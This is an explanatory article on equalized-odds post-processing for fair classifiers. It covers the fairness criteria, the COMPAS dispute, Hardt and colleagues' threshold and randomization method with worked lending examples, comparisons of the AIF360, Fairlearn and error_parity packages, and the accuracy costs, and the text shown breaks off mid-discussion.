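# Equalized odds post-processing and trust in deployed models

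## What are equalized odds and post-processing?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the models that banks, employers and courts use to decide whether to grant a loan, offer an interview or release a defendant. A classifier meets the criterion when it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every demographic group. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their race or sex, and people who would default also have the same chance of approval across groups. Post-processing is a way to meet the criterion by changing how an existing model's outputs become decisions, without changing the model itself. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named equalized odds and set out a post-processing method for achieving it.

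### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually works in two steps. The model gives each person a score, which is higher the more likely a positive outcome is, and the organization gives the positive decision to everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Hardt and colleagues note that American lenders commonly set the threshold for prime-rate loans at a credit score of 620. A higher threshold excludes more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid. The lender can avoid this tradeoff only if the score perfectly separates people who would repay from people who would default.

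Counting the mistakes requires knowing the true outcomes. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people who get the positive decision, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who get it. The table shows these rates for an invented lender with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups.

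| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (truly positive) | 500 | 500 |
| Would default (truly negative) | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted, would repay | 400 | 350 |
| Accepted, would default | 50 | 100 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| False positive rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lender refuses 30 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group B, compared with 20 per cent in group A. It is also twice as likely to approve a future defaulter from group B as one from group A. Yet it approves 450 people from each group, so comparing only the number of approvals would not reveal either difference.

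### Five criteria of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and five of them recur in the debate over equalized odds. In these definitions, Y is the true outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ is the decision, and R is the score. G is the protected attribute used to compare groups, such as race or sex, and a and b are any two groups. P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among people who meet the condition after it.

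*Equalized odds* makes the decision independent of the group, given the true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. The invented lender meets neither requirement.

*Equal opportunity* keeps the requirement for truly positive people and drops the rest:

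P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Hardt and colleagues offered a weaker version of equalized odds for cases where the positive outcome should earn a benefit, such as repaying a loan or doing well enough at work to merit promotion. In the loan example, it requires that people who would repay get the loan equally often in every group, but lets the rates for people who would default differ. The lender fails this version too, because its approval rate for people who would repay is 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in the other.

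*Demographic parity* takes no account of the true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate. The lender meets this criterion, approving 45 per cent of each group. A major objection is that a firm can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still match the percentages, as Hardt and colleagues point out. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, adds that the carelessly chosen group then performs worse and so acquires a bad track record. In the table, 22 per cent of group B's borrowers would default, against 11 per cent of group A's. Demographic parity also conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ, because a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it, though it would satisfy equalized odds.

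*Predictive parity* starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Predictive parity requires positive decisions to be right equally often in every group. The lender doesn't meet this requirement, because its positive decisions are right 89 per cent of the time in group A and 78 per cent in group B.

*Calibration within groups* concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold:

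P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

If scores are calibrated, seven in ten applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. We cannot tell from the table whether the lender's scores are calibrated, because it records only decisions. Calibration also does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose that everyone above the threshold scores 0.9 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90 per cent of accepted applicants repay in the first group and 60 per cent in the second.

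Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are close to calibrated within groups, even without a fairness constraint. *Classification* reports a standard model trained without one to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women. A vendor who shows that a score is calibrated within groups has therefore often shown little more than that the model was trained well.

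The chapter traces similar criteria to the literature on educational and employment testing of the 1960s and 1970s, when American psychologists asked whether entrance tests were fair to black candidates. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that each group's share of positive predictions should equal its share of positive outcomes, and that testers should set different thresholds for different groups to achieve this. This was a form of post-processing, 45 years before Hardt and colleagues, though for a different criterion. Computer scientists later rediscovered much of this work. Many of them now use "independence" for demographic parity, "separation" for equalized odds and "sufficiency" for the family of criteria that includes predictive parity and calibration.

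### Why ignoring the protected attribute does not suffice

An older and simpler idea is to withhold race or sex from the model. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features encode the missing attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a résumé or a browsing history can reveal gender. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) lists postal code, employment history and spending patterns as stand-ins for race in credit scoring.

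Features that each reveal little about a person's gender can together identify it quite well. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan wrote, visiting pinterest.com had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation was far too small to identify anyone's gender, but a browsing history contains a great many like it. If an engineer deletes the gender column, training can recover the same signal from the remaining columns and produce in effect the same model. A short list of hand-picked features may not contain the deleted information, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that deletion can do harm even then, because the right medication sometimes depends on race for legitimate reasons.

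Using the same score threshold for everyone does not equalize error rates either. When Hardt and colleagues applied a single credit-score threshold to American data from 2003, they found that among people who did not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. They could see this only because their data recorded race. A lender that doesn't know which group its applicants belong to cannot fill in the table above, so it cannot find out whether its error rates differ between groups.

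### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, a dispute over software called COMPAS made error rates a public test of fairness. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. American courts used such scores to set bail and, in some states, in sentencing. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation published by the news organization ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

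When the model predicts reoffending, a positive decision is a high-risk label, which is unwelcome to the person who gets it, unlike a loan approval. A false positive is someone who was labelled high-risk and did not reoffend, whereas in lending it is someone who got a loan and then defaulted.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants, treating every score above the "low" band (5 or more) as higher risk. Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new offence in two years, 805 had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 44.9 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23.5 per cent (349 of 1,488). False negatives were more common among white defendants, as 47.7 per cent of those who reoffended had a low-risk score, compared with 28.0 per cent of black defendants who reoffended.

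Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion outright. It argued that the journalists had used statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, and that with the correct statistics the scales were equally accurate for both. ProPublica's own counts partly support this. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. These rates are close to predictive parity, but *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested the same data and found the difference between the groups statistically significant. The gap of four percentage points is still much smaller than the 21-point gap in false positive rates.

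Northpointe and ProPublica both had their arithmetic right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they were measuring different things, and that the two measures cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, by ProPublica's definition. Northpointe grouped defendants by their risk label and counted how often the label proved correct, while ProPublica grouped them by whether they reoffended and counted how often the score had misclassified them.

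ProPublica's way of counting errors appeals to the people being labeled. A defendant who stays out of trouble cares about his own chance of being labeled by mistake, and he gains nothing from the label usually being right about other people. *Classification* frames the issue as who bears the burden of misclassification. Hardt and colleagues, whose paper is dated five months after the ProPublica story, similarly favor equalized odds because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who can collect better data and build a better model.

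Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, group the statistical criticisms of ProPublica's approach to COMPAS into two: it neglects base rates, and its focus on false positives neglects the dangerous people whom a score misses. They answer that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. This is a serious point, and it applies to ProPublica's analysis as well as Northpointe's defence, since ProPublica also counted arrests. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, then some of the "true outcomes" (Y) in every formula above are wrong, and a score that satisfies equalized odds on those records may conceal unequal treatment.

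### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

An organization that finds unequal error rates can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting or resampling records. In-processing changes the training itself. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes one such technique, in which a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalized whenever the second is correct. Post-processing changes only the outputs. For equalized odds, that means setting a separate threshold for each group and randomizing some decisions where thresholds alone cannot equalize both error rates. Some classifications add a fourth point. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) has an entry for "intra-processing", which works on a trained model while it is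 in use, without further training.

Post-processing appeals to deployers mostly because it doesn't require access to the model's training data or code. Many organizations that use a model did not build it. Narla observes that the vendor may retrain the model on its own schedule, or the customer may only receive predictions through a programming interface. Such customers can't change how the model is trained, so correcting its outputs may be their only option. Post-processing also requires little information. To fit the correction, an engineer needs the joint statistics of score, group and outcome, which are essentially the kind of counts in the table above. After that, each new case requires only a score and a group. Hardt and colleagues add that because aggregate figures suffice, an engineer could even fit the correction under formal privacy protection.

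*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) calls post-processing a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates, but it is far from the most common remedy for bias in general. According to *BiasGuard* (2025), only about 16 per cent of roughly 350 studies of bias mitigation explored post-processing. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found post-processing in 17.2 per cent of the GitHub projects it examined and pre-processing in 37.9 per cent. Perhaps people who publish their own code tend to control their own data, and so have less need of a method designed for people who do not.

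Post-processing requires the deployer to know each person's group when making a decision and to openly apply different thresholds to different groups, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan record as a common objection. Hardt and colleagues wrote that better features and more data are always an alternative, and that deployers should apply the correction only when that is no longer an option.

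## How does the method adjust a model's decisions?

Many different decision rules can satisfy equalized odds. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies it, because its true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in every group. A lender that approves everyone does too. Hardt and colleagues therefore assign a loss to each kind of mistake and look for the rule that satisfies the criterion with the lowest average loss. They consider only rules that use the model's output and the person's group. The search is simpler when the output is a yes or no than when it is a score.

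### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

An engineer who sees only "yes" or "no" has few options. Everyone in group A with a "yes" looks the same, so the correction can only give all of them the same chance of keeping it. The same goes for everyone with a "no". The whole correction therefore consists of two probabilities per group, or four for two groups:

p = the chance that a "yes" stays a "yes"

q = the chance that a "no" becomes a "yes"

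These probabilities fix the group's new error rates. A creditworthy applicant ends up with a loan either because the correction kept a "yes" or because it reversed a "no", and the same is true of a future defaulter:

new true positive rate = p × (old true positive rate) + q × (1 − old true positive rate)

new false positive rate = p × (old false positive rate) + q × (1 − old false positive rate)

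Setting p and q to 0 or 1 gives four simple rules. For the invented lender from the first table, whose model has error rates of 0.1 and 0.8 in group A and 0.2 and 0.7 in group B, they lead to these pairs (false positive rate first, then true positive rate):

| Rule | p | q | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Leave the labels alone | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.7) |
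| Reverse every label | 0 | 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical, each group's four pairs are the corners of a quadrilateral. Varying p and q between 0 and 1 reaches every point inside it and none outside. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the engineer needs to search only where the two quadrilaterals overlap. Here the overlap is all of group B's quadrilateral, which lies inside group A's. The model separates repayers from defaulters better in group A, and random flipping can worsen a classifier but not improve it.

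To choose among the common points, let c₁ be the cost of approving a defaulter and c₂ the cost of refusing someone who would repay. The problem is then to minimize the average cost

c₁ × P(Y = 0) × FPR + c₂ × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

where the common rates FPR and TPR must satisfy

TPR = 0.8 p(A) + 0.2 q(A) = 0.7 p(B) + 0.3 q(B)

FPR = 0.1 p(A) + 0.9 q(A) = 0.2 p(B) + 0.8 q(B)

and all four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Each expression multiplies the unknowns by constants and adds the results, which makes this a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. A linear program of this kind always has a best solution at a corner of the region being searched, so for this lender it is enough to check four points by hand. If both mistakes cost the same, the average cost is simply the share of wrong decisions. That share is 50 per cent at (0, 0), 25 per cent at (0.2,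 0.7), 75 per cent at (0.8, 0.3) and 50 per cent at (1, 1).

The best common point is (0.2, 0.7), which is where group B already stands, so its decisions do not change. Group A has to move there from (0.1, 0.8), which means solving

0.8 p + 0.2 q = 0.7

0.1 p + 0.9 q = 0.2

The solution is p = 59/70 and q = 9/70. In group A, a "yes" has about an 84 per cent chance of being kept, and a "no" has about a 13 per cent chance of becoming a "yes". On average, the correction cancels 71 of the group's 450 approvals and gives loans to 71 of its 550 refused applicants. Of these roughly 140 changes, about 120 turn a correct decision into a mistake and about 20 do the reverse. Group A's accuracy falls from 85 to 75 per cent, while group B's stays at 75 per cent. Nobody in group B gains anything. Philosophers call this "leveling down", as the documentation of the software package Fairlearn notes.

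The point (0.2, 0.7) remains the best one as long as a bad loan costs between 3/8 and 3.5 times as much as a missed good one. If a bad loan costs five times as much, a lender with no fairness constraint would follow the model in group A and refuse everyone in group B. Under equalized odds, its cheapest option is to refuse everyone in both groups. This extreme result arises partly because the lender has only labels to work with. With scores, it could become more selective without refusing everyone.

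Group B's quadrilateral lay entirely inside group A's, but often neither group's contains the other's. Suppose a cautious model yields (0.1, 0.6) in one group and a lenient one yields (0.3, 0.9) in another, with base rates of one half and equal costs. The best common point is where two edges cross, at about (0.22, 0.65). In the first group, every approval stands and 13 per cent of refusals become approvals. In the second, every refusal stands and 28 per cent of approvals become refusals. Accuracy drops from 75 per cent in the first group and 80 per cent in the second to 72 per cent in both, so even the group with the less accurate model loses accuracy.

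### Correcting decisions based on a score

A score ranks people whom a yes-or-no label lumps together, and this gives the engineer more to work with. Each threshold t produces one pair of error rates in group a:

(P(R > t | Y = 0, G = a), P(R > t | Y = 1, G = a))

The ROC curve is the set of all these pairs. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nobody passes. As the threshold falls, the curve rises to (1, 1), where everyone passes. The closer the curve comes to the top left corner, the better the score separates the two outcomes.

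Separate thresholds for each group can equalize both error rates only at a point that lies on every group's ROC curve. The curves may meet only at the two ends, or they may cross at a point with a poor balance of errors. Hardt and colleagues construct an example in which separate thresholds are enough. One group's scores are shifted upward by a constant, so the two groups' curves have exactly the same shape but reach each point at different thresholds. Thresholds that differ by that constant then achieve equalized odds with no further adjustment, but there is no particular reason to expect real scores to follow this pattern.

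In the general case, the method picks between two thresholds at random. Suppose a strict threshold gives a group the rates (0.1, 0.6) and a looser one gives it (0.3, 0.8). If the lender uses each threshold half the time, the group's rates are the averages, (0.2, 0.7). The random choice affects only applicants who score between the two thresholds. Those above the strict threshold always get the loan, and those below the looser one never do. Changing how often the lender uses each threshold moves the group's rates along the straight line between the two points.

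Mixing thresholds in this way can reach any point in the curve's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around it. (Hardt and colleagues ignore points below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), since those are worse than random guessing.) The common points are those in every group's hull. The best of them always lie on the upper left edge of this shared region, and at each false positive rate the edge follows whichever group has the lowest curve. The group the model serves worst therefore sets the limit for the others, which is why Hardt and colleagues expect the criterion to encourage better models.

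A group with a higher curve has to give up some accuracy to meet that limit. Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants, half of them creditworthy, and a threshold between the strict and the loose one would give it a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.75. The target is (0.2, 0.7), because the other group can do no better. Between the strict and loose thresholds there are 200 applicants, of whom 100 would repay. The middle threshold would approve 75 of those 100 along with 50 future defaulters, while the coin toss approves only 50 of them along with 50 future defaulters. By design, the method does not use the score to choose among applicants within that band, although doing so would be more accurate.

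The last step is to find the point on the shared edge with the lowest expected loss. Hardt and colleagues use ternary search, which compares the loss at two positions along the edge, discards the outer third next to the position with the higher loss, and repeats until the range narrows to a point. This works because the loss has only one local minimum along the edge. The 2016 paper's loss formula for scores leaves out how common each outcome is, which makes no difference when the base rate is one half but can matter a good deal otherwise. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) includes these frequencies, as does the lender's linear program above.

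### Why equal opportunity needs no randomness

Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match, so the groups must be at the same height on the graph but can differ in horizontal position. If a group's ROC curve is continuous, it passes through every height from 0 to 1, so for any target rate the group has a threshold that achieves it exactly. Hardt and colleagues' method can therefore give each group one fixed threshold and search for the target rate with the lowest total loss. One threshold per group is generally not enough for equalized odds, because each group has to match two rates and a threshold is only one adjustable number.

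The argument holds only when there is a score and the curve is continuous. With only labels, the invented lender still has to randomize, though less than before. Its best way to satisfy equal opportunity is to cancel one in eight of group A's approvals at random and leave every refusal in place. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.7, while the false positive rates are 8.75 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. Group A's accuracy is 80.6 per cent, compared with 75 per cent under equalized odds.

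An ROC curve drawn from real data is a staircase, because the data cover a finite number of people, and two groups' steps are rarely at the same heights. Scores with few values make this worse. The ten COMPAS scores allow only eleven thresholds, including the ones that everyone or no one passes. Matching the groups' rates exactly therefore usually requires some random decisions. In an example from Fairlearn, a model predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. To equalize the true positive rates of men and women exactly, the software labels every woman who scores above 0.110 as a likely readmission, and each woman who scores between 0.096 and 0.110 has a 37 per cent chance of the same label. For men, the band runs from 0.099 to 0.104 and the chance is 0.2 per cent. An engineer willing to accept a very slight mismatch could drop the randomness here.

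### Allowing a small gap

Equalized odds in its strict form allows no difference at all between groups. Cruz and Hardt work with a relaxed form in which the rates may differ by at most r:

|FPR(a) − FPR(b)| ≤ r and |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| ≤ r, for every pair of groups a and b

Setting r to 0 restores the strict criterion, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint altogether. The relaxed problem is harder to solve. Under the strict criterion all groups share one point, so the search involves only two numbers. Once a gap is allowed, each group has its own point, and the average cost depends on the error rates of the whole population:

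FPR = the sum over groups of P(G = a | Y = 0) × FPR(a)

TPR = the sum over groups of P(G = a | Y = 1) × TPR(a)

The weights make each group count in proportion to its share of the truly negative or truly positive people. Each group's point must also lie in that group's own convex hull. In a finite data set the hull is a polygon, so this requirement is a set of linear inequalities, and each limit on a gap is a pair of them. The relaxed problem is therefore a linear program too, with two unknowns per group.

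The results below come from applying the program to the invented lender's labels. Group B stays at (0.2, 0.7) in every row, with 75 per cent accuracy.

| Largest gap allowed (r) | Group A's error rates | "Yes" kept | "No" turned into "yes" | Group A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.7) | 84% | 13% | 75% |
| 0.05 | (0.15, 0.75) | 92% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.8) | 100% | 0% | 85% |

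Allowing a gap of five percentage points halves the amount of flipping. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot for a score, the same allowance removes the need for randomness because each group's point can move to the edge of its own hull. How much a relaxation helps thus depends on how far apart the groups' curves are. Choosing the allowed gap, r, is not a technical matter, and neither the criterion nor the program specifies how to choose it. A lender that picked r = 0.1 here could report that it had applied an equalized-odds correction without changing any decisions.

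### Different rules with the same error rates

Once the program has chosen a target point for a group, there are usually many ways to reach it. For labels, the lender can make the same correction without using flipping probabilities. It chooses two in seven of group A's applicants at random, ignores the model's decisions for them, and approves 45 per cent of them by lot. It follows the model for the rest. Each applicant's chance of a loan is the same as it would be with the flipping probabilities, which is 59/70 if the model approves the applicant and 9/70 if it rejects them.

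When a model produces scores, rules with the same error rates can treat individuals quite differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants whose group has to move from (0.2, 0.75) to (0.2, 0.7), the lender could toss a coin between the strict and loose thresholds. This changes about 100 decisions compared with the middle threshold, all among the 200 people with scores near the cut-off. Alternatively, the lender could keep the middle threshold, ignore the score for one applicant in eleven, and approve a fifth of those by lot. This changes only about 44 decisions, but chance could then affect any applicant, and even the one with the highest score would face a 7 per cent risk of refusal. Fixed odds can also give two similar people in the same group very different chances, which Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) call a clear violation of individual fairness.

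Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use this freedom for a second optimization. They first find the best error rates within the groups' hulls, then look for the rule that reaches them with the fewest expected label flips. Their method can also handle several fairness criteria at once. Predictive parity is a ratio and does not fit directly into a linear program, so they fix a common value for it, solve the program, and repeat over a grid of values. In a test that imposed demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, each with a tolerance of 0.05, the method flipped about 6 per cent of decisions on the COMPAS data and 3 per cent on American census data. These flips are in addition to any changes already made by the group-specific thresholds.

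Jiang and Dobriban criticize the 2016 paper for treating label flipping and threshold search separately, which they say limits the error rates it can reach. This is true of flipping labels from one fixed threshold, but the criticism is less convincing for the version that uses scores, since a mixture of thresholds already covers the whole hull. For a single criterion, their method mainly adds a way to choose among rules that Hardt and colleagues treated as interchangeable. Minimizing flips is one reasonable basis for that choice, but a lender may prefer more flips if they affect only borderline cases, as the example of the 1,000 applicants shows. Jiang and Dobriban suggest future work on confining the randomness to part of the population.

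### What the software does

Engineers rarely write this correction from scratch. Three open-source Python packages offer it, and the differences between them can change who gets a loan.

AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, works on labels. Its code in *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) solves the linear program in four probabilities for exactly two groups, which the user designates as privileged and unprivileged. A bank that wants to compare four racial groups has to merge them into two. The code minimizes the false positive rate minus the true positive rate, summed over both groups, rather than maximizing accuracy. The two rates therefore get equal weight however rare the positive outcome is. For the invented lender this gives the same answer as before, because half of its applicants would repay. If only 10 per cent in each group would repay, and the model's error rates were unchanged,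 the most accurate common rule would be to refuse everyone, which would make 90 per cent of decisions correct. IBM's code would still produce a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.7, with 79 per cent of decisions correct. Many lenders would find that more useful than refusing everyone, but they should know that the code sets the weighting of errors and does not let them change it.

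The code chooses which decisions to change from a batch of cases, rather than randomizing each person's decision separately. It calculates how many labels to flip, rounds that number down, and flips that many at random. With the probabilities worked out above, a batch needs at least seven approved applicants from group A before the code cancels one approval, and at least eight refused applicants before it reverses one refusal. If the lender submits each application separately, both numbers round down to zero and the correction never changes anything. An engineer who tested the code on a large file would see equal error rates and might not discover the problem until the system was in use.

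Fairlearn's tool, ThresholdOptimizer, follows the version for scores. For equalized odds it steps through a grid of false positive rates, 1,000 by default, and looks for the best point that all the groups can reach. The user can choose to maximize either accuracy or balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct decisions among truly positive and truly negative people. A group whose curve lies above the chosen point needs to come down to it. The software does this by ignoring the score with some probability and tossing a biased coin instead:

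P(positive label) = s × c + (1 − s) × (p₀ × [score > t₀] + p₁ × [score > t₁])

Here, s is the probability of ignoring the score, c is the probability that the coin gives a positive label, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of using each threshold, which add up to 1. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

The documentation gives a worked example of this by race for the hospital model, where a positive label predicts readmission. The curve for Asian patients lies above all the others, so the software ignores their scores most often, in 44.5 per cent of cases, compared with 7.1 per cent for white patients. When the software ignores the score, the coin gives a positive label 51.1 per cent of the time. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score has a 23 per cent chance of a positive label, and one with the highest possible score has a 22 per cent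 chance of a negative one. For white patients both chances are below 4 per cent. Fairlearn's documentation warns that a rule that gives everyone some chance of a positive label, regardless of their score, is unacceptable in some applications. The warning seems justified here, because if the hospital used the labels to decide on follow-up care, it would turn away more than a fifth of the Asian patients whom its model ranked as most at risk.

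Before version 0.10, Fairlearn used a classifier's labels by default instead of its scores, so older projects may have discarded the information that makes this version of the method more powerful. Fairlearn also retrains the model it is given by default, so a customer who wants to correct a finished model has to turn on the "prefit" option.

Fairlearn has recently added a tolerance for most of its fairness criteria, but not for equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt's package, error_parity, provides one for equalized odds. It builds the groups' hulls, solves the relaxed program, and constructs a randomized classifier at each group's target point. The user can set the cost of each kind of error and choose how to measure the distance between groups. By default the package uses the larger of the two gaps, which is 0.1 for the invented lender. It can also add the gaps together, giving 0.2, or take the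 straight-line distance between the two points, giving 0.14. A tolerance of 0.1 would leave the lender's decisions unchanged under the default measure but change them under the other two.

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | error_parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Labels | Thresholds on scores, plus a coin toss | Thresholds on scores, with randomization |
| Number of groups | Two | Two or more | Two or more |
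| What it optimizes | Equal weight on both error rates | Accuracy or balanced accuracy | Average cost, set by the user |
| Gap allowed under equalized odds | No | No | Yes |
| Needed for fitting | True outcomes, model's labels, groups | True outcomes, features to score, groups | True outcomes, features or scores, groups |
| Needed for each decision | Model's label, group | Features to score, group | Features to score, group |

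All three packages need group membership again for each new applicant. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* cautions that a deployer may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it.

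## What does it cost in accuracy, and do other methods do better?

The equalized-odds correction lowered the invented lender's overall accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent, and all of the loss was in group A. A real organization may lose more or less, depending on how unevenly its model performs across groups. It may also be able to use other methods, most of which involve retraining the model. Researchers long assumed that these methods would sacrifice less accuracy.

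### The lowest curve sets the limit

The group with the lowest ROC curve sets the limit for the others because no choice of thresholds or coin tosses can supply information that its scores lack. At every false positive rate f, therefore:

highest common TPR at f = the smallest, over all groups a, of the highest TPR that group a can reach at f

If the curves cross, the limit comes from one group's curve when lending is strict and from another's when it is lenient. Adding a group to the comparison can lower the limit but never raise it.

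The limit does not depend on the size of the worst-served group. If group B made up only 1 per cent of the lender's applicants, the correction would reduce overall accuracy from 84.9 per cent to 75 per cent. The lender would lose almost ten percentage points instead of five because its model works poorly for that 1 per cent.

Under equal opportunity, the relative size of the groups does affect which adjustment loses the least accuracy. When the two groups are equally large, the lender loses least by lowering group A's true positive rate to 0.7. Once group A is about twice as large as group B, the lender loses less by raising group B's rate to 0.8, which it does by approving a third of that group's refused applicants at random. If group B is 1 per cent of applicants, this lowers overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

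### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost for a lender using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had compiled for a report to Congress. The scores run from 300 to 850. The protected attribute was race, grouped as Asian, black, Hispanic and white. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months.

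The hypothetical lender makes money on people whose chance of default is below 18 per cent, so it loses 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much by approving a defaulter as by refusing someone who would have repaid. With no fairness constraint, the lender earns the most by setting a separate threshold for each group. The table shows how much of that profit remains under four other rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
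|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using one threshold for everyone costs the lender almost nothing, but under that rule creditworthy black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equalized odds costs the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The score predicted default best for white people, and equal opportunity lets the lender keep using that extra accuracy, while equalized odds does not. Equalized odds also leads to more cautious lending, which makes it slightly harder for creditworthy people of every race to get a loan.

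The invented lender's losses are similar to the real figures, but only by coincidence. If it earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses one on each default, its profit is 600 units without a constraint, 556 (93 per cent) under equal opportunity and 500 (83 per cent) under equalized odds. Demographic parity, the most expensive rule in the credit study, costs this lender nothing because it already approves 45 per cent of each group. The order of the rules in the table therefore depends on the data, particularly on how much the groups' base rates differ.

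The 80.2 per cent figure is also not a forecast of what a bank would lose. The 18 per cent default rate covers trouble on any account a person holds, while the rate for an individual new loan is only about 2 per cent. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. Their calculation of the lender's profit depends only on the two kinds of error and leaves out interest rates and loan sizes.

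### When correcting a finished score is enough

These losses come from imposing equalized odds on a particular score. Another method might satisfy the same criterion at a lower cost, for example by training a different model from the start. Hardt and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the original score is the best one that the data allow. That ideal score is each person's true chance of a positive outcome, given their features X and their group G:

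R*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = a)

The Bayes optimal score, R*, is the true probability of the outcome given a person's features and group. A theorem states that among all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, including ones that use every feature in the data, at least one of the most accurate uses only R* and the person's group. This holds however the two kinds of error are weighted. Post-processing R* can find that classifier.

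The proof starts with any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however complicated. A new rule gives each applicant the decision that the classifier would make for someone picked at random from the same group with the same ideal score. The two people have the same chance of repaying, so the new rule has the same error rates in each group and the same average loss as the classifier. It depends only on score and group, so it is one of the rules that post-processing can choose from.

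No real model produces the ideal score exactly, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using an imperfect one. Let d be the largest difference between the real and the ideal score's error rates, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

loss after correcting the real score ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

When d is 0.01, the corrected classifier's expected loss is at most 0.028 higher than that of the best possible classifier that satisfies equalized odds. When d is 0.1, the bound is 0.28, which is too loose to be very useful. A lender cannot calculate d directly because nobody observes people's true chances of repaying. The ideal score also takes group membership into account, so the guarantee may not cover a vendor's score that leaves race out. The bound compares the corrected model only with other classifiers that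 satisfy equalized odds and, as Hardt and colleagues point out, the corrected model can still be much less accurate than the original.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly post-processing can do when the model is not close to ideal. Srebro, who helped develop the 2016 method, also co-wrote this paper. In its example, group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature does. Of the people with a positive outcome, 95 per cent belong to group 1, and of those with a negative outcome, 95 per cent belong to group 0. The other feature, a yes or no, matches the outcome 90 per cent of the time in both groups.

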